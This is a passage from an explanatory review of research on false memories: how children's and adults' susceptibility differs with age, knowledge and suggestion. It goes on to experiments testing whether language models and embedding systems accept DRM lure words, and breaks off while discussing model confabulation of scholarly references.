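Most researchers build their lists from words that adults associate with the lure. Young children may associate other words with it, so their low rate of false memories could be partly due to lists that don't suit them.

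*Analyzing False Memories in Children With Associative Lists Specific for Their Age* (Carneiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 320 Portuguese speakers: 128 preschoolers aged 3 and 4, and 64 people in each of three older groups (ages 7–8, 11–12 and adults). The researchers chose 16 critical lures that even preschoolers knew. For each lure, they built a separate list for each age group from the words that people of that age most often associated with it. The total strength of the links was almost the same across ages, averaging 0.71 in children's lists and 0.72 in adults' lists.

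The preschoolers showed considerable false recall but had fewer false memories than the other groups. In a second experiment, with 64 preschoolers and preadolescents, participants had more false recall with lists suited to their own age group than with lists made for the other. Both experiments suggest that knowledge is part of the cause.

The lists also differed in length, from 8 words for preschoolers to 15 for adults. Longer lists usually produce more false memories, so the difference in length could have exaggerated the remaining age difference. However, Howe and colleagues found that the strength of the links mattered rather than the number of words, and Carneiro and colleagues had matched the strength.

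Two 2008 studies, one by Metzger and others and one by Anastasi and Rhodes, also used lists built from children's associations. Wimmer and Howe report that in all three studies the rise in false memories with age became considerably smaller but did not disappear. Differences in which words children associate therefore explain part of the rise. The rest could come from more automatic activation or better gist extraction, but we can't tell which from these lists.

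Knowing more increases false memories for only some related words. Carneiro, Albuquerque and Fernandez (2009), in *Opposite developmental trends for false recognition of basic and superordinate names*, compared children aged 3–5 with children aged 10–12. The older children falsely recognised more basic names, such as *dog*, but fewer superordinate names, such as *animal*. False memories therefore depend on which connections a child has at a given age, as well as how many.

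### Words that sound alike

In Dewhurst and Robinson's *False Memories in Children* (2004), rhyming errors gave way to errors of meaning as children got older. In Holliday and Weekes's 2006 experiment, false recognition on lists of similar-sounding words fell with age. These results count against the idea that older children are simply readier to accept anything that resembles a list, which should also have increased their errors based on sound.

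Fuzzy-trace theory easily explains the fall if similar-sounding words give older children no common meaning to extract, while better verbatim memory helps them reject the lure. In associative-activation theory, similarity of sound is one kind of association, so the theory could fit either a rise or a fall. But it better explains the later finding that false recall increases with age when all the words on a list sound like a single lure, because those words would all activate the lure directly.

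People may also handle the two kinds of resemblance differently. Liu and Brainerd reanalysed one set of experiments with related pictures and another with similarly spelled words. The gist parameters for old and new items correlated at about 0.8 to 0.9 for the pictures, but only 0.42 for the words. Because one set used pictures and the other used words, the kind of resemblance may not be the only reason for the difference.

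*A global matching model of choice and response times* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) explains both kinds of error with a single retrieval mechanism. In this computer model, a person compares a test word with all the studied words at once, by meaning and by form. The overall similarity drives a race between "old" and "new", and the winner determines both the answer and how long it takes. The model reproduces high false recognition of lures. It does not address age, but if it is right, the opposite age trends for meaning and sound could come from changes in how children represent words, without two different kinds of retrieval.

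### Teaching young children to use categories

Experimenters can also change how children use what they already know. Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher did this in *When Development and Learning Decrease Memory* (2004). According to Ohio State University's *Children Can Have A Better Memory Than Adults (At Least Sometimes)* (2004), 77 children averaging 5 years old and 71 college students looked at 30 pictures of cats, bears and birds. Some participants first learned that one cat had "beta cells inside its body" and then judged whether each animal had them too, without knowing that a memory test would follow.

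In that test, the children scored 31% and the adults 7%. When participants simply tried to remember the pictures, the children scored 27% and the adults 42%. These scores must already include a correction for guessing, since someone answering at random would get about half of the pictures right.

Fisher and Sloutsky (2004), in *The Development of Induction*, repeated the test with 149 people in four age groups and reported the errors separately. The memory test included cats that participants had seen and new cats as lures.

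| Age group | Old pictures accepted, plain study | New cats accepted, plain study | Old pictures accepted, after beta-cell task | New cats accepted, after beta-cell task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 59% | 71% | 56% |
| 7 | 75% | 40% | 77% | 45% |
| 12 | 79% | 39% | 79% | 59% |
| Adults | 88% | 40% | 81% | 74% |

The beta-cell task raised the adults' false alarms from 40% to 74% but hardly changed the 5-year-olds'. Fisher and Sloutsky argue that adults only checked whether each animal was a cat, whereas young children compared its appearance with the first cat's and so noticed the details.

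They then taught 27 other 5-year-olds and 15 other 7-year-olds that animals with the same name belong together and share hidden properties. The training used rabbits, dogs and lions, none of which appeared in the experiment. Afterwards, neither group could reliably tell old cats from new ones. Their average sensitivity scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.58 at age 5 and 0.57 at age 7, compared with 0.69 and 0.74 for the untrained children. When the test came two weeks after training, the 7-year-olds still scored close to chance (0.59), but the 5-year-olds were nearly back to the untrained level (0.67).

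The effect is clearer in the 7-year-olds. The gap between their average rates of accepting old pictures and new cats was 32 percentage points without training and 14 with it. Among the 5-year-olds, the gap was 15 points without training and 17 with it, but both rates were higher after training, so part of the change may be that these children became more willing to say "old".

Critics have also questioned why untrained children did so well. Wilburn and Feeney, in *On similarity and category-based induction in adults and children*, found that children looked at the pictures for longer than adults did, and that the children's later memory was worse when they could look for only a quarter of a second. So the children's advantage may have come from longer viewing, whatever method of reasoning they used. Viewing time doesn't explain the adults' losses, though. Hayes, McKinnon and Sweller, in *The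 Development of Category-Based Induction*, found that adults' recognition suffered whether viewing times were fixed or participants set their own pace.

*Attention and the Development of Inductive Generalization* reports that 5-year-olds also remembered individual items better than adults when both groups had just been taught new categories, so the adults were not misled by long familiarity with the categories. Using a category seems to have worsened their memory by drawing attention away from detail, which in fuzzy-trace theory would mean weaker verbatim traces. Associative-activation theory offers less of an explanation, since the lures were new pictures of a kind of animal that everyone had already seen.

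### Football experts

Comparing people of the same age who know different amounts rules out age as an explanation. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) tested 40 undergraduates aged 18 to 23. The students studied 11 animal names that are also names of American football teams, such as *dolphins*, *broncos* and *falcons*, and a separate list of 11 body parts. After ten minutes of an unrelated task, they tried to recall both lists. The lures were three team names left off the first list (*eagles*, *panthers* and *cardinals*) and three body parts left off the second (*leg*, *head* and *nose*).

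The students then took a 30-question football quiz and were divided by score into two groups of 20. Those who knew more about football recalled more of the studied animals and falsely recalled more of the missing teams. Group membership accounted for about 36% of the variation in correct recall and 14% of the variation in false recall. The groups did not differ in either kind of recall for body parts, so the football experts weren't generally better at remembering or more willing to guess.

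The experiment is small, with only three football lures, and students were not randomly assigned to be football fans. But it reproduces the main features of the age trend, more true recall and more false recall, in people of similar age. Castel and colleagues cite similar results for baseball experts and business students. They suggest that lures may come to mind through association or because people use the category to guide recall, so the result doesn't favour either theory of the age trend.

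Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025) argue in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise* that such errors do not show worse memory. They tested how well American football and ice hockey fans recognized team logos. Fans accepted more unseen logos from their own sport than from the other, but they also accepted more of the logos they had seen, and they could tell seen from unseen logos equally well in both sports. The researchers conclude that the logos of the fans' own sport were already familiar to them before the experiment, and that the fans could not tell where this familiarity came from. When tested with unfamiliar photographs of games, fans remembered those of their own sport better.

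Extra familiarity could lead fans to say they recognize more logos, both seen and unseen, without changing how well they can tell the two apart. They would still have more false memories. Wixted and Stretch made a similar argument in their reply about DRM lures.

Differences in knowledge can also change which age group makes more errors. Rosendaul and colleagues describe an experiment in which 4- and 9-year-olds heard a story about a class trip to a zoo. When only the older children had a category for some of the animals, such as predators, the older children were more likely to report animals of that kind that had not been in the story. Rosendaul and colleagues also report that when younger children know more than older ones about a subject, the younger children tend to make more of these associative errors.

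## When do false memories fall with age instead?

Young children usually accept a false detail supplied by someone else more often than older children and adults do. By contrast, false memories that come from a person's own knowledge tend to become more common with age.

In 1993, Ceci and Bruck reviewed 18 experiments on suggestibility in different age groups. According to Rosendaul and colleagues, suggestibility fell with age in 15 of them. In-Mind's *Children are poor witnesses. Or are they?* describes a 1911 test in which Varendonck suggested an unknown person to 22 children, and 17 reported details about the person. Research expanded after American investigations of alleged abuse at day-care centres in the 1980s, in which interviewers had praised the answers they expected, doubted the others and told children what other children had said.

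Otgaar and colleagues describe a well-known study by Ceci, Ross and Toglia (1987) in which children aged 3 to 12 heard a story about a girl who had a stomach ache on her first day at school. A day later, some of them received information implying that she'd had a headache. On a later recognition test, the 3- and 4-year-olds accepted the headache most often. Rosendaul and colleagues report that the researchers controlled for social pressure in two of their four experiments and concluded that false suggestions had altered the children's memories, though the children may also have wanted to please an adult.

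Suggestion can produce false memories of whole events. In an experiment that Howe and Otgaar describe, about 33% of preschoolers came to falsely remember a hot-air balloon ride or catching a hand in a mousetrap. In another, researchers told children that, at age 4, they had been abducted by aliens in a UFO or had almost choked on a sweet. Children aged 7 to 8 formed more false memories of both events than children aged 11 to 12. Fake newspaper articles that described such events as common in the area increased false memories in both age groups.

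The decline with age has exceptions. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* lists 29 papers on misinformation, and in most of them younger participants were more suggestible. In two of the papers, the age difference appeared after a short delay but not after a week. In another, which used slides of *Star Wars* episodes, younger participants were less suggestible than older ones.

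### Where the false detail comes from

In their 2008 review, Brainerd and colleagues linked the rise in false memories with age to how people connect events by meaning. Researchers usually build on this to explain both trends, saying that errors increase with age when they come from connections of meaning people make themselves, and decrease when they come from social pressure or weak memory for detail.

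The headache experiment shows why the second part of this rule is plausible. Even a 4-year-old knows what a headache is, and once someone has mentioned one, the child doesn't need to infer it. Children can avoid the error by remembering that the story said "stomach ache", or that the headache was mentioned somewhere other than in the story. Rosendaul and colleagues report that source monitoring, the ability to keep track of where a memory came from, generally improves through childhood and adolescence and declines from about age 50.

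In the DRM task, participants supply the critical lure themselves, but better source monitoring should still help them reject it. Howe and Otgaar therefore point out that source monitoring predicts the fall in suggested errors with age but not the rise in spontaneous ones.

In-Mind describes experiments by Principe and colleagues that produced similar errors through rumour and through children's own inferences. Preschoolers watched a magic show in which a rabbit trick failed, and some then overheard adults saying that the rabbit had escaped. Two weeks later, these children and classmates who could have picked up the rumour reported a loose rabbit as often as children who had really seen one. In a later experiment, the only evidence was a nibbled carrot. Younger children were less likely than older ones to infer that the rabbit had escaped and to elaborate on the story.

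Knowing how an event usually goes can make memory more or less accurate, depending on whether the event went that way. In one experiment that Rosendaul and colleagues describe, 6-year-olds were better than 4-year-olds at reporting that a doctor had checked their heart with a stethoscope. But expecting this check can also lead a child to report it when the doctor skipped it. In another experiment, 6-year-olds remembered thieves who did not fit gender stereotypes more accurately than older children did, apparently because the older children more firmly expected thieves to be men.

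### Cases that do not fit the rule

The rise with age doesn't always appear, even on ordinary DRM lists. The early experiment in which 5-year-olds falsely recalled more lures than adults did used lists of words related in meaning, and nobody made any suggestions to the participants. Half of them saw a picture with each word, which reduced false memories in every age group. A single experiment doesn't outweigh the many that found a rise, but it shows that related words and a wide age range don't guarantee one.

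The video experiment from Otgaar's laboratory is a clearer exception, because the same people showed both trends. According to Howe and Otgaar, children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12 and adults studied DRM lists and watched videos. One showed a street fight but left out a policeman on a motorcycle. The youngest children had the fewest false memories for the lists, as usual, but children had more than adults for the videos. These errors came from the participants' own expectations, so they should have risen with age.

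Scientific American's *Kids' False Memories Reveal Quirks of Learning* suggests that the laboratory got similar results with scenes because children rely on the gist of a scene, while adults draw more on specific details. The usual explanation for DRM lists is instead that adults rely more on gist. The two explanations can both be true if, as Otgaar and colleagues suggest, a scene makes its theme obvious even to children. Finding the theme more quickly would then no longer make adults more prone to error, but they would still remember details better.

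Other experiments used suggestions but did not find the usual fall, including the zoo experiment with 4- and 9-year-olds by Ceci, Papierno and Kulkofsky. As Otgaar and colleagues explain, the researchers first showed children 257 sets of three pictures and asked which picture in each set did not belong. They used the answers to work out which things each age group considered similar. One to three months later, children heard an illustrated story in which, for example, a boy and a girl saw an eagle. Two days after that, some children were falsely told it had been a robin. Children of both ages were more likely to accept a suggested animal if their own age group associated it closely with the real one.

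In another experiment from Otgaar's laboratory, pairs of participants looked at what they thought were the same pictures, but each person's version contained an object missing from the other's. They then discussed what they had seen. Children and adults were equally likely to later report an object that only their partner had seen, but after a correction for response bias, adults were more likely to do so.

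Whether false memories rise or fall with age therefore depends on whether the suggestion comes from outside, whether people need knowledge to find it convincing, and whether younger children have that knowledge.

### Misleading suggestions about videos

*The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* tested this idea in four experiments, using videos built like DRM lists. To make the first videos, the researchers asked 20 adults to list things related to words such as *pistol* in a café robbery. The video showed common answers, such as a hat, a black jacket and a silver necklace, but no pistol. Participants then heard a recording of a supposed eyewitness who mentioned the pistol, and later judged which things had been in the video. Some of the missing details, like the pistol, were central to the theme, and others were peripheral.

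The first experiment also included a neutral video of a postman. The third and fourth experiments used a new video of a bank robbery, and half of the participants received the misinformation in an interview, through questions such as what colour the robber's pistol was.

The table shows how often participants accepted suggested details, before correction for guessing. The last column gives the researchers' conclusions, which are based on corrected scores.

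| Experiment and missing details | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: ages 6–7, 11–12, adults** | | | | |
| Café robbery, central | 12% | 46% | 48% | Reversal |
| Café robbery, peripheral | 58% | 74% | 56% | Reversal |
| Postman, central | 70% | 80% | 46% | Reversal |
| Postman, peripheral | 30% | 58% | 29% | Reversal |
| **2: ages 4–6, 7–9, 10–12** | | | | |
| Café robbery, central | 30% | 62% | 57% | Reversal |
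| Café robbery, peripheral | 57% | 72% | 74% | Reversal |
| **3: ages 7–8, adults** | | | | |
| Bank robbery, central | 80% | – | 57% | Smaller age difference |
| Bank robbery, peripheral | 70% | – | 75% | Reversal |
| **4: ages 4–5, 7–8, 11–12** | | | | |
| Bank robbery, central | 66% | 88% | 73% | Reversal |
| Bank robbery, peripheral | 53% | 70% | 82% | Reversal |

The second and fourth experiments, with 70 and 158 children, give the best evidence of a reversal. In both, the youngest children accepted the fewest suggestions. Acceptance rose more steadily with age for peripheral details than for central ones, where the middle age group accepted the most. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the youngest and oldest children on central details was not quite statistically significant.

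In the third experiment, the researchers found a reversal for peripheral details and no reliable age difference for central ones. Their closing summary does not match that analysis, because it places the two reversals in the interview condition and the two smaller age differences in the eyewitness condition. They had expected the social pressure of an interview to bring back the usual decline with age, but it did not in either experiment.

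The tally of reversals in 12 of 14 video conditions seems generous. It includes both kinds of detail in the postman video, although the rise between the two groups of children was not statistically significant and adults accepted far fewer central details than the youngest children did. In the café robbery video, the youngest children oddly accepted 12% of the central details after a suggestion but 42% when nobody had suggested them. Each figure comes from only about a dozen children, so chance may explain part of the age difference.

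The correction for guessing also affects the comparisons with adults. The researchers used *d*′, a sensitivity measure that here compares how often people accept suggested details with how often they accept unrelated ones. In the third experiment, children accepted 80% of central suggestions and 4% of unrelated items. By the standard formula, those rates give a *d*′ of about 2.6, but the children's average in the paper is 8.2. The formula gives infinite values for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers have to substitute other numbers, and that choice may have strongly influenced the averages. The experiments are good evidence that the usual decline can disappear, and even reverse among children, but weaker evidence that adults are more suggestible than children.

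The same participants also studied DRM lists. In the first experiment, those who made more DRM errors tended to accept more suggestions about the videos, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.38 after controlling for age. The later experiments found this correlation only for some details. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* found no relationship between DRM errors and ordinary misinformation errors. Both results could be right if knowledge of meaning contributes to misinformation errors only when the suggestion fits many related details.

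### Learning to reject false memories

As children grow up, they also get better at catching their own errors. *Children's Use of Memory Editing Strategies to Reject Source Misinformation* (2018) discusses two strategies. In recollection rejection, a person rejects an event because they remember something that contradicts it, such as the stomach ache. In diagnostic monitoring, they reject it because it does not come to mind the way a real event should. Both strategies depend on abilities that develop throughout childhood.

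In one form of this reasoning, people can reject a false event because they think they would remember it if it had happened (Ghetti and Alexander, 2004, *If it happened I would remember it*). According to *Rejection of False Events in Childhood*, this strategy develops substantially during childhood, which may help explain why children are vulnerable to false memories.

Ghetti, Castelli and Lyons (2010) concluded in *Knowing about Not Remembering* that young children have specific difficulties with monitoring their memory rather than a general one. In their study, only older children and adults were more confident in rejecting bizarre items than common ones, as they should be if they expect to remember anything bizarre. Rosendaul and colleagues report that young children monitor their memory better when they know a subject well, such as the characters in a favourite cartoon.

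The DRM experiment with pictures also found an age difference in monitoring. Older children and adults were more confident in their true memories than in their false ones, whether or not they had seen pictures. Younger children were more confident in their true memories only if they had seen pictures.

An older child should be better able to reject a false story about a UFO because they would expect to remember such an event. That expectation is less useful for deciding whether they heard the word *chair*, because hearing one more ordinary word isn't memorable.

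In a simple model, false memories can either rise or fall with age given the same improvement in monitoring. Let A be the chance that a false detail comes to mind and seems familiar, and M the chance that the person then rejects it. The false-memory rate is A × (1 − M).

| Invented figures | A | M | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, child | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| Word list, adult | 80% | 40% | 48% |
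| Suggested detail, child | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Suggested detail, adult | 90% | 40% | 54% |

In the word-list test, association grows faster with age than monitoring does, so errors increase. When a detail is suggested, nearly everyone thinks of it, so only monitoring differs with age, and errors decrease. A scene with an obvious theme might work similarly. Ghetti proposed a more detailed version of this idea, which Brainerd and colleagues discussed in 2008.

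To explain the results with misleading videos, we also have to assume that M depends on how well a false detail fits what a person knows, as well as on their general skill at monitoring. The supposed eyewitness mentioned the pistol to everyone, so A should have been high at every age. If older children still accepted the pistol more often, their knowledge of robberies must have made the suggestion harder to reject.

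### Children's testimony

Researchers disagree about how courts should use these findings. Brainerd and colleagues object that courts have treated the decline in false memories with age as settled science, and Howe and Otgaar argue that a witness's age is not a valid guide to reliability. Otgaar and colleagues describe a case in which a 6-year-old said she had seen her father stab her mother to death. A psychologist for the defence argued that she had spontaneously formed a false memory, because children are especially prone to them. Otgaar, writing for the prosecution, found no signs of suggestion and replied that young children can be less likely to form spontaneous false memories. The judge accepted the girl's statement and sentenced the father to 18 years in prison. However, *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* notes that many studies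 have found children more vulnerable than adults to suggestive questions, and argues that this can limit the reliability of their testimony. Otgaar and colleagues also acknowledge that DRM errors have not predicted other kinds of false memory, so results from word lists can't establish that a particular child is reliable. Rosendaul and colleagues recommend extra care when interviewing preschoolers, but not dismissing their evidence because of their age. Their recommendation seems to fit the research better, since how a statement first arose can matter more than the witness's age.

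## Do language models accept the missing word in the same list test?

Language models usually reject the missing word. When they can look back at the DRM list in their prompt, they accept far fewer critical lures than adults do. Only a few experiments have tested this, mostly with models that are now old or fairly small. The results conflict on whether larger models accept more lures or fewer.

### Small and large models

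In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models a series of memory tests from psychology. A 2025 version of the paper included the DRM task. They tested six models, a small and a large one from each of the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Lures correctly rejected | Errors on lures |
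|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 8B | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 70B | 98.9% | 1.1% |

In both of these families, the larger model made fewer errors on lures, the reverse of the human age trend. Qwen 7B did no worse on lures than on control words, so it showed no DRM effect.

Other results in the 2026 version suggest a reason for the improvement. All six models could repeat 50 digits in order with at least 99% accuracy, while people typically manage about seven digits. Repeating 15 digits backwards was harder, and the larger models did much better at it. Accuracy rose from 21% to 59% in Gemma, from 18% to 83% in Llama and from 0% to 51% in Qwen. Larger models may be better at working with the exact contents of a prompt, which is all a model needs to reject a lure. This is a guess based on other tasks, because the tests listed in the 2026 version no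 longer include the DRM task.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found something different in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists, then asked it to label 48 test words "old" or "new". Half of the test words came from those lists. The rest were the lures for the eight lists, plus four lures and twelve ordinary words from four lists the model had not seen. In one condition, the model did some arithmetic before the test.

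According to the paper's 2026 revision, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, with or without the arithmetic. It accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also recognised every studied word but accepted no lures. If GPT-4.1 is much larger than these two models, as seems likely, the larger model accepted more lures.

### How much do the results really conflict?

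With only eight lures in each test, an acceptance rate of 11.4% amounts to less than one lure per test, and the gap between lures and other unstudied words is about half a lure. Cao and colleagues call the result "highly consistent" with the human effect. The effect is in the same direction, but Roediger and McDermott's students accepted 84% of lures.

The zeros for the small models are also weak evidence, because each model took the test only once per condition. If its answers were independent, a model that accepted 11.4% of lures on average would have a 38% chance of accepting none of eight. At the 6.8% rate that de Langis and colleagues found for their Llama 8B, the chance would be 57%. So the two sets of results could both be right.

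The comparison between GPT-4.1 and the small models also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between companies' products, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.1's size. Comparing models within a family, as de Langis and colleagues did, isolates the effect of scale better, but two sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend.

The prompts differed too. Cao and colleagues told their models to act as participants in a memory experiment, which might encourage humanlike mistakes, and they used one prompt for all the models in the word-list test. In their 2026 version, de Langis and colleagues wrote 30 variants of the prompt for each task, because a model's answers can change considerably with the wording. With a single prompt, a general difference between models is hard to distinguish from a difference in how they respond to that particular wording.

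Another problem is that the lists are famous. Many articles about false memory explain that *bed*, *rest* and *awake* point to *sleep*, and a language model may have been trained on them. A larger model is likely to have learned more about the DRM task, and could reject *sleep* because it identifies the word as the lure. New lists with less well-known lures would help rule this out.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues wrote that the small models showed "poor generalization ability", but their revised version describes the same results as perfect discrimination. Either description could be right. A model might reject *sleep* because it makes no connection between the listed words, or it might make the connection but still answer correctly after checking the list. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which happened.

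### False recognition from similarity alone

One way to look for the connection is to measure similarity of meaning without asking a model a question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and search systems use embeddings to find relevant passages. Texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, a · b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when two embeddings a and b point in the same direction.

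In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 24 DRM lists, using an embedding model called BGE-large that represents each text with 1,024 numbers. They counted a lure as falsely recognised if its similarity to the list was above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose one at which the system accepted no unrelated words. At that threshold, it accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%), which they compare with a human rate of about 55%.

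The lures clearly resemble their lists, but the close match with people is less impressive than it looks. Roediger and McDermott's 55% was for recall, and their students accepted many more lures in recognition, which is the closer comparison. The result also depends on the system. In a second paper, *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) report that a system built on a smaller embedding model, MiniLM, accepted only 5 of 24 lures (20.8%). They attribute the difference to the thresholds and to tighter clusters of related words in BGE-large. The larger embedding model made more of these errors, but size may have had nothing to do with it, because only two models were compared and their retrieval methods differed.

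Both papers report exactly 58.3% for BGE-large, but they give different thresholds without explanation, 0.82 in the first and 0.864 in the second.

*The Price of Meaning* includes a proof that changing the threshold can't always fix the problem. Suppose a system gives a word with embedding x the score f(x) = w · x, and accepts the word if its score is at least τ. Suppose also that the lure's embedding c is a weighted average of the studied words' embeddings, with weights aᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then:

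f(c) = a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + … + aₖf(xₖ)

A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so any threshold that accepts all of the studied words must also accept the lure. For example, if three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.93, an equal mixture of them scores 0.89, so a threshold low enough to accept all three words will also accept the mixture.

Real lures are only approximately such averages. If the mismatch lowers the lure's score by at most δ, and every studied word passes the threshold by at least m, the lure still passes whenever δ is smaller than m. Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures met this condition, so a threshold that accepted every studied word should have accepted all 24. The threshold in the experiment accepted only 14, so it presumably rejected some studied words too.

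They conclude that scale alone will not remove false recognition from systems that retrieve by meaning. But their proof covers only systems that decide by this kind of score. It doesn't cover a system that can check an exact record of the list, or a search engine that matches keywords, which accepted no lures in their tests.

A language model with the list in its prompt has a word-for-word record of it. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B each of the 24 lists and asked whether the lure was on it. The model rejected every lure in all five repetitions, although they report that its internal representations of lures and studied words were too similar to tell apart. If so, the model connected the lures with the studied words but avoided the error because it could check each lure against the text.

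### When the prompt gets crowded

Checking the exact text works less well when the text is long. In another experiment by Barman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B almost always found a target fact when the prompt contained fewer than 100 competing facts, but almost never when it contained more than 200.

GPT-4.1 also made many more recognition errors in a longer test. Cao and colleagues gave it 980 pairs, each made up of an invented object name and an invented location name. They then tested it on 1,960 pairs, half of them new combinations of the same names. Each name had appeared in between one and 20 of the studied pairs. The researchers counted a pair as accepted if the model gave "old" a higher probability than "new".

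| | Studied pairs accepted | New combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Names that appeared in 1 pair | 97% | 17% |
| Names that appeared in 20 pairs | 99% | 53% |
| First part of the test | 96% | 13% |
| Last part of the test | 99% | 65% |

The model kept recognising the real pairs but accepted more and more false ones as the names became familiar and the conversation grew longer. Cao and colleagues point out that global matching, the idea behind *A global matching model of choice and response times*, predicts this.

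GPT-4.1's low error rate on DRM lists may be partly because the lists are short. But the errors in the longer test are of a different kind. The names in that test were nonsense, so knowing more about the meanings of words could not have caused the errors. An experiment closer to the human one would put hundreds of DRM lists in one prompt and compare models of several sizes.

### Taking away the exact record

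Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found a way to get language models to accept lures often. They used hybrid models, which keep two records of a prompt. The attention layers store a separate entry for each piece of text in a key-value cache and can look up any entry later. The recurrent layers combine all the text into a fixed-size state, which they update with each new piece. As a prompt gets longer, the cache grows, but the recurrent layers have to compress more text into the same space.

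The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers ran the model on a list of 8 to 10 words and saved both records.
2. They kept both records, only the attention cache, or only the recurrent state.
3. They then asked a question such as whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list, and the model answered yes or no.

Each run used 100 lists related to a missing lure, 100 lists unrelated to the test word and 100 lists that contained the test word. The related lists came from Roediger and McDermott's materials, which contain far fewer than 100 lists, so many of the 100 probably overlapped. The researchers also checked that the saved recurrent state affected the model's output, because some software ignores it without an error message.

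With both records, none of the six models accepted any lures, and they recognised at least 97% of the words that were present. The next table shows how often the models answered yes with only one record.

| Model | Recurrent state only: lures | Unrelated words | Words present | Attention cache only: lures | Unrelated words | Words present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
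| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% | 20% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 11% | 86% |

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B responded much like Roediger and McDermott's students. It accepted 93% of the words on the list, 89% of the lures and 1% of the unrelated words, while the students accepted 86%, 84% and 2%.

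Lure acceptance did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It fell sharply in the largest Qwen model, but that model also recognised fewer than half of the words on the list, so the fall doesn't show that it was better at telling lures from words on the list. In the Falcon models, acceptance rose and then fell. The results for the two largest models are less certain because they come from a single run, while the others combine three.

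### Are these verbatim and gist traces?

The two records can be compared to the two kinds of memory in fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store exact words (verbatim traces) separately from their meaning (gist traces). The attention cache seems to work like verbatim traces. When asked for a particular entry from a short dictionary in the prompt, the Qwen and Falcon models were right 64% to 99% of the time with only the cache, and never with only the recurrent state. The recurrent state is more like a gist trace, since it supports *sleep* after a list of related words but can't supply the words themselves.

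The match is loose, though. Afendulev and colleagues instead compare the two records to explicit and implicit memory, and the recurrent state carries more than the meaning of a list. It also preserves an instruction to answer in French or to talk like a pirate, and it retains some information about the parts of words. In another test, the list contained words such as *sunflower* and *moonlight*, and the question was about *sunlight*. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations. When the list contained only one of the two parts, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which part was present. This error resembles a young child's rhyming errors as much as an adult's errors of meaning.

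The division is also less clear in the larger models. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures whichever record the researchers kept, so keeping the exact entries was not enough to prevent the error.

Afendulev and colleagues caution that some of the model's errors may come from the deletion itself and not from what the remaining record contains. The two records normally develop together, so deleting one puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training. To avoid this, they combined the attention cache from one prompt with the recurrent state from another, so that both records were complete. When the prompts contained different dictionaries and asked for answers in different languages, Qwen3.5-4B always took the dictionary entry from the first prompt and the language from the second. This supports the view that the two records have different functions. But they did not use this method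 with the DRM lists, so the deletion itself may still explain some of the lure results.

### What a list in the prompt can't test

The context window is the text that a model can use while it writes an answer, including the prompt. If the list is in the context window, the model can check it again during the test, like a student with the list on a sheet of paper. Participants in a DRM experiment have to rely on what they stored, and their verbatim traces may be weak by the time of the test.

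A model needs parametric knowledge to connect *bed* and *rest* with *sleep*, but not to check whether *sleep* was on the list. A larger model could have much richer associations and still make fewer errors, because it is also better at checking the list. The test combines both changes in one score, so it can't separate them.

The conjoint-recognition equations multiply every route to a false memory by 1 − R, where R is the chance of recollection rejection. If a model rejects 99% of lures by checking the list, its false-memory rate can't exceed 1%, however strongly the lures fit. The rate would barely change even if the model's associations grew tenfold with scale, so good list-checking can hide their growth almost completely.

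A low error rate on these tests therefore gives little reason to expect larger models to also avoid plausible errors when they answer from memory. Questions about facts learned in training test this better, because the model can't check its answer against text in the prompt.

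## Do larger models make fewer factual errors, and are the remaining ones less random?

Larger models make fewer factual errors when all models answer from memory. A larger share of their remaining errors are repeated every time the model is asked, and more accurate models more often choose the same wrong answers. This pattern may not hold for very hard questions, and repeated or shared errors aren't necessarily plausible.

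### Recalling scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from economics to biometric voter registration. SourceVerify, an automatic checking service, compared the title, authors, year, journal and identifier of each of the 8,913 references with those of real works. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradicted details lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a recall quality between 0 and 1.

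They then fitted a curve to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. These models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

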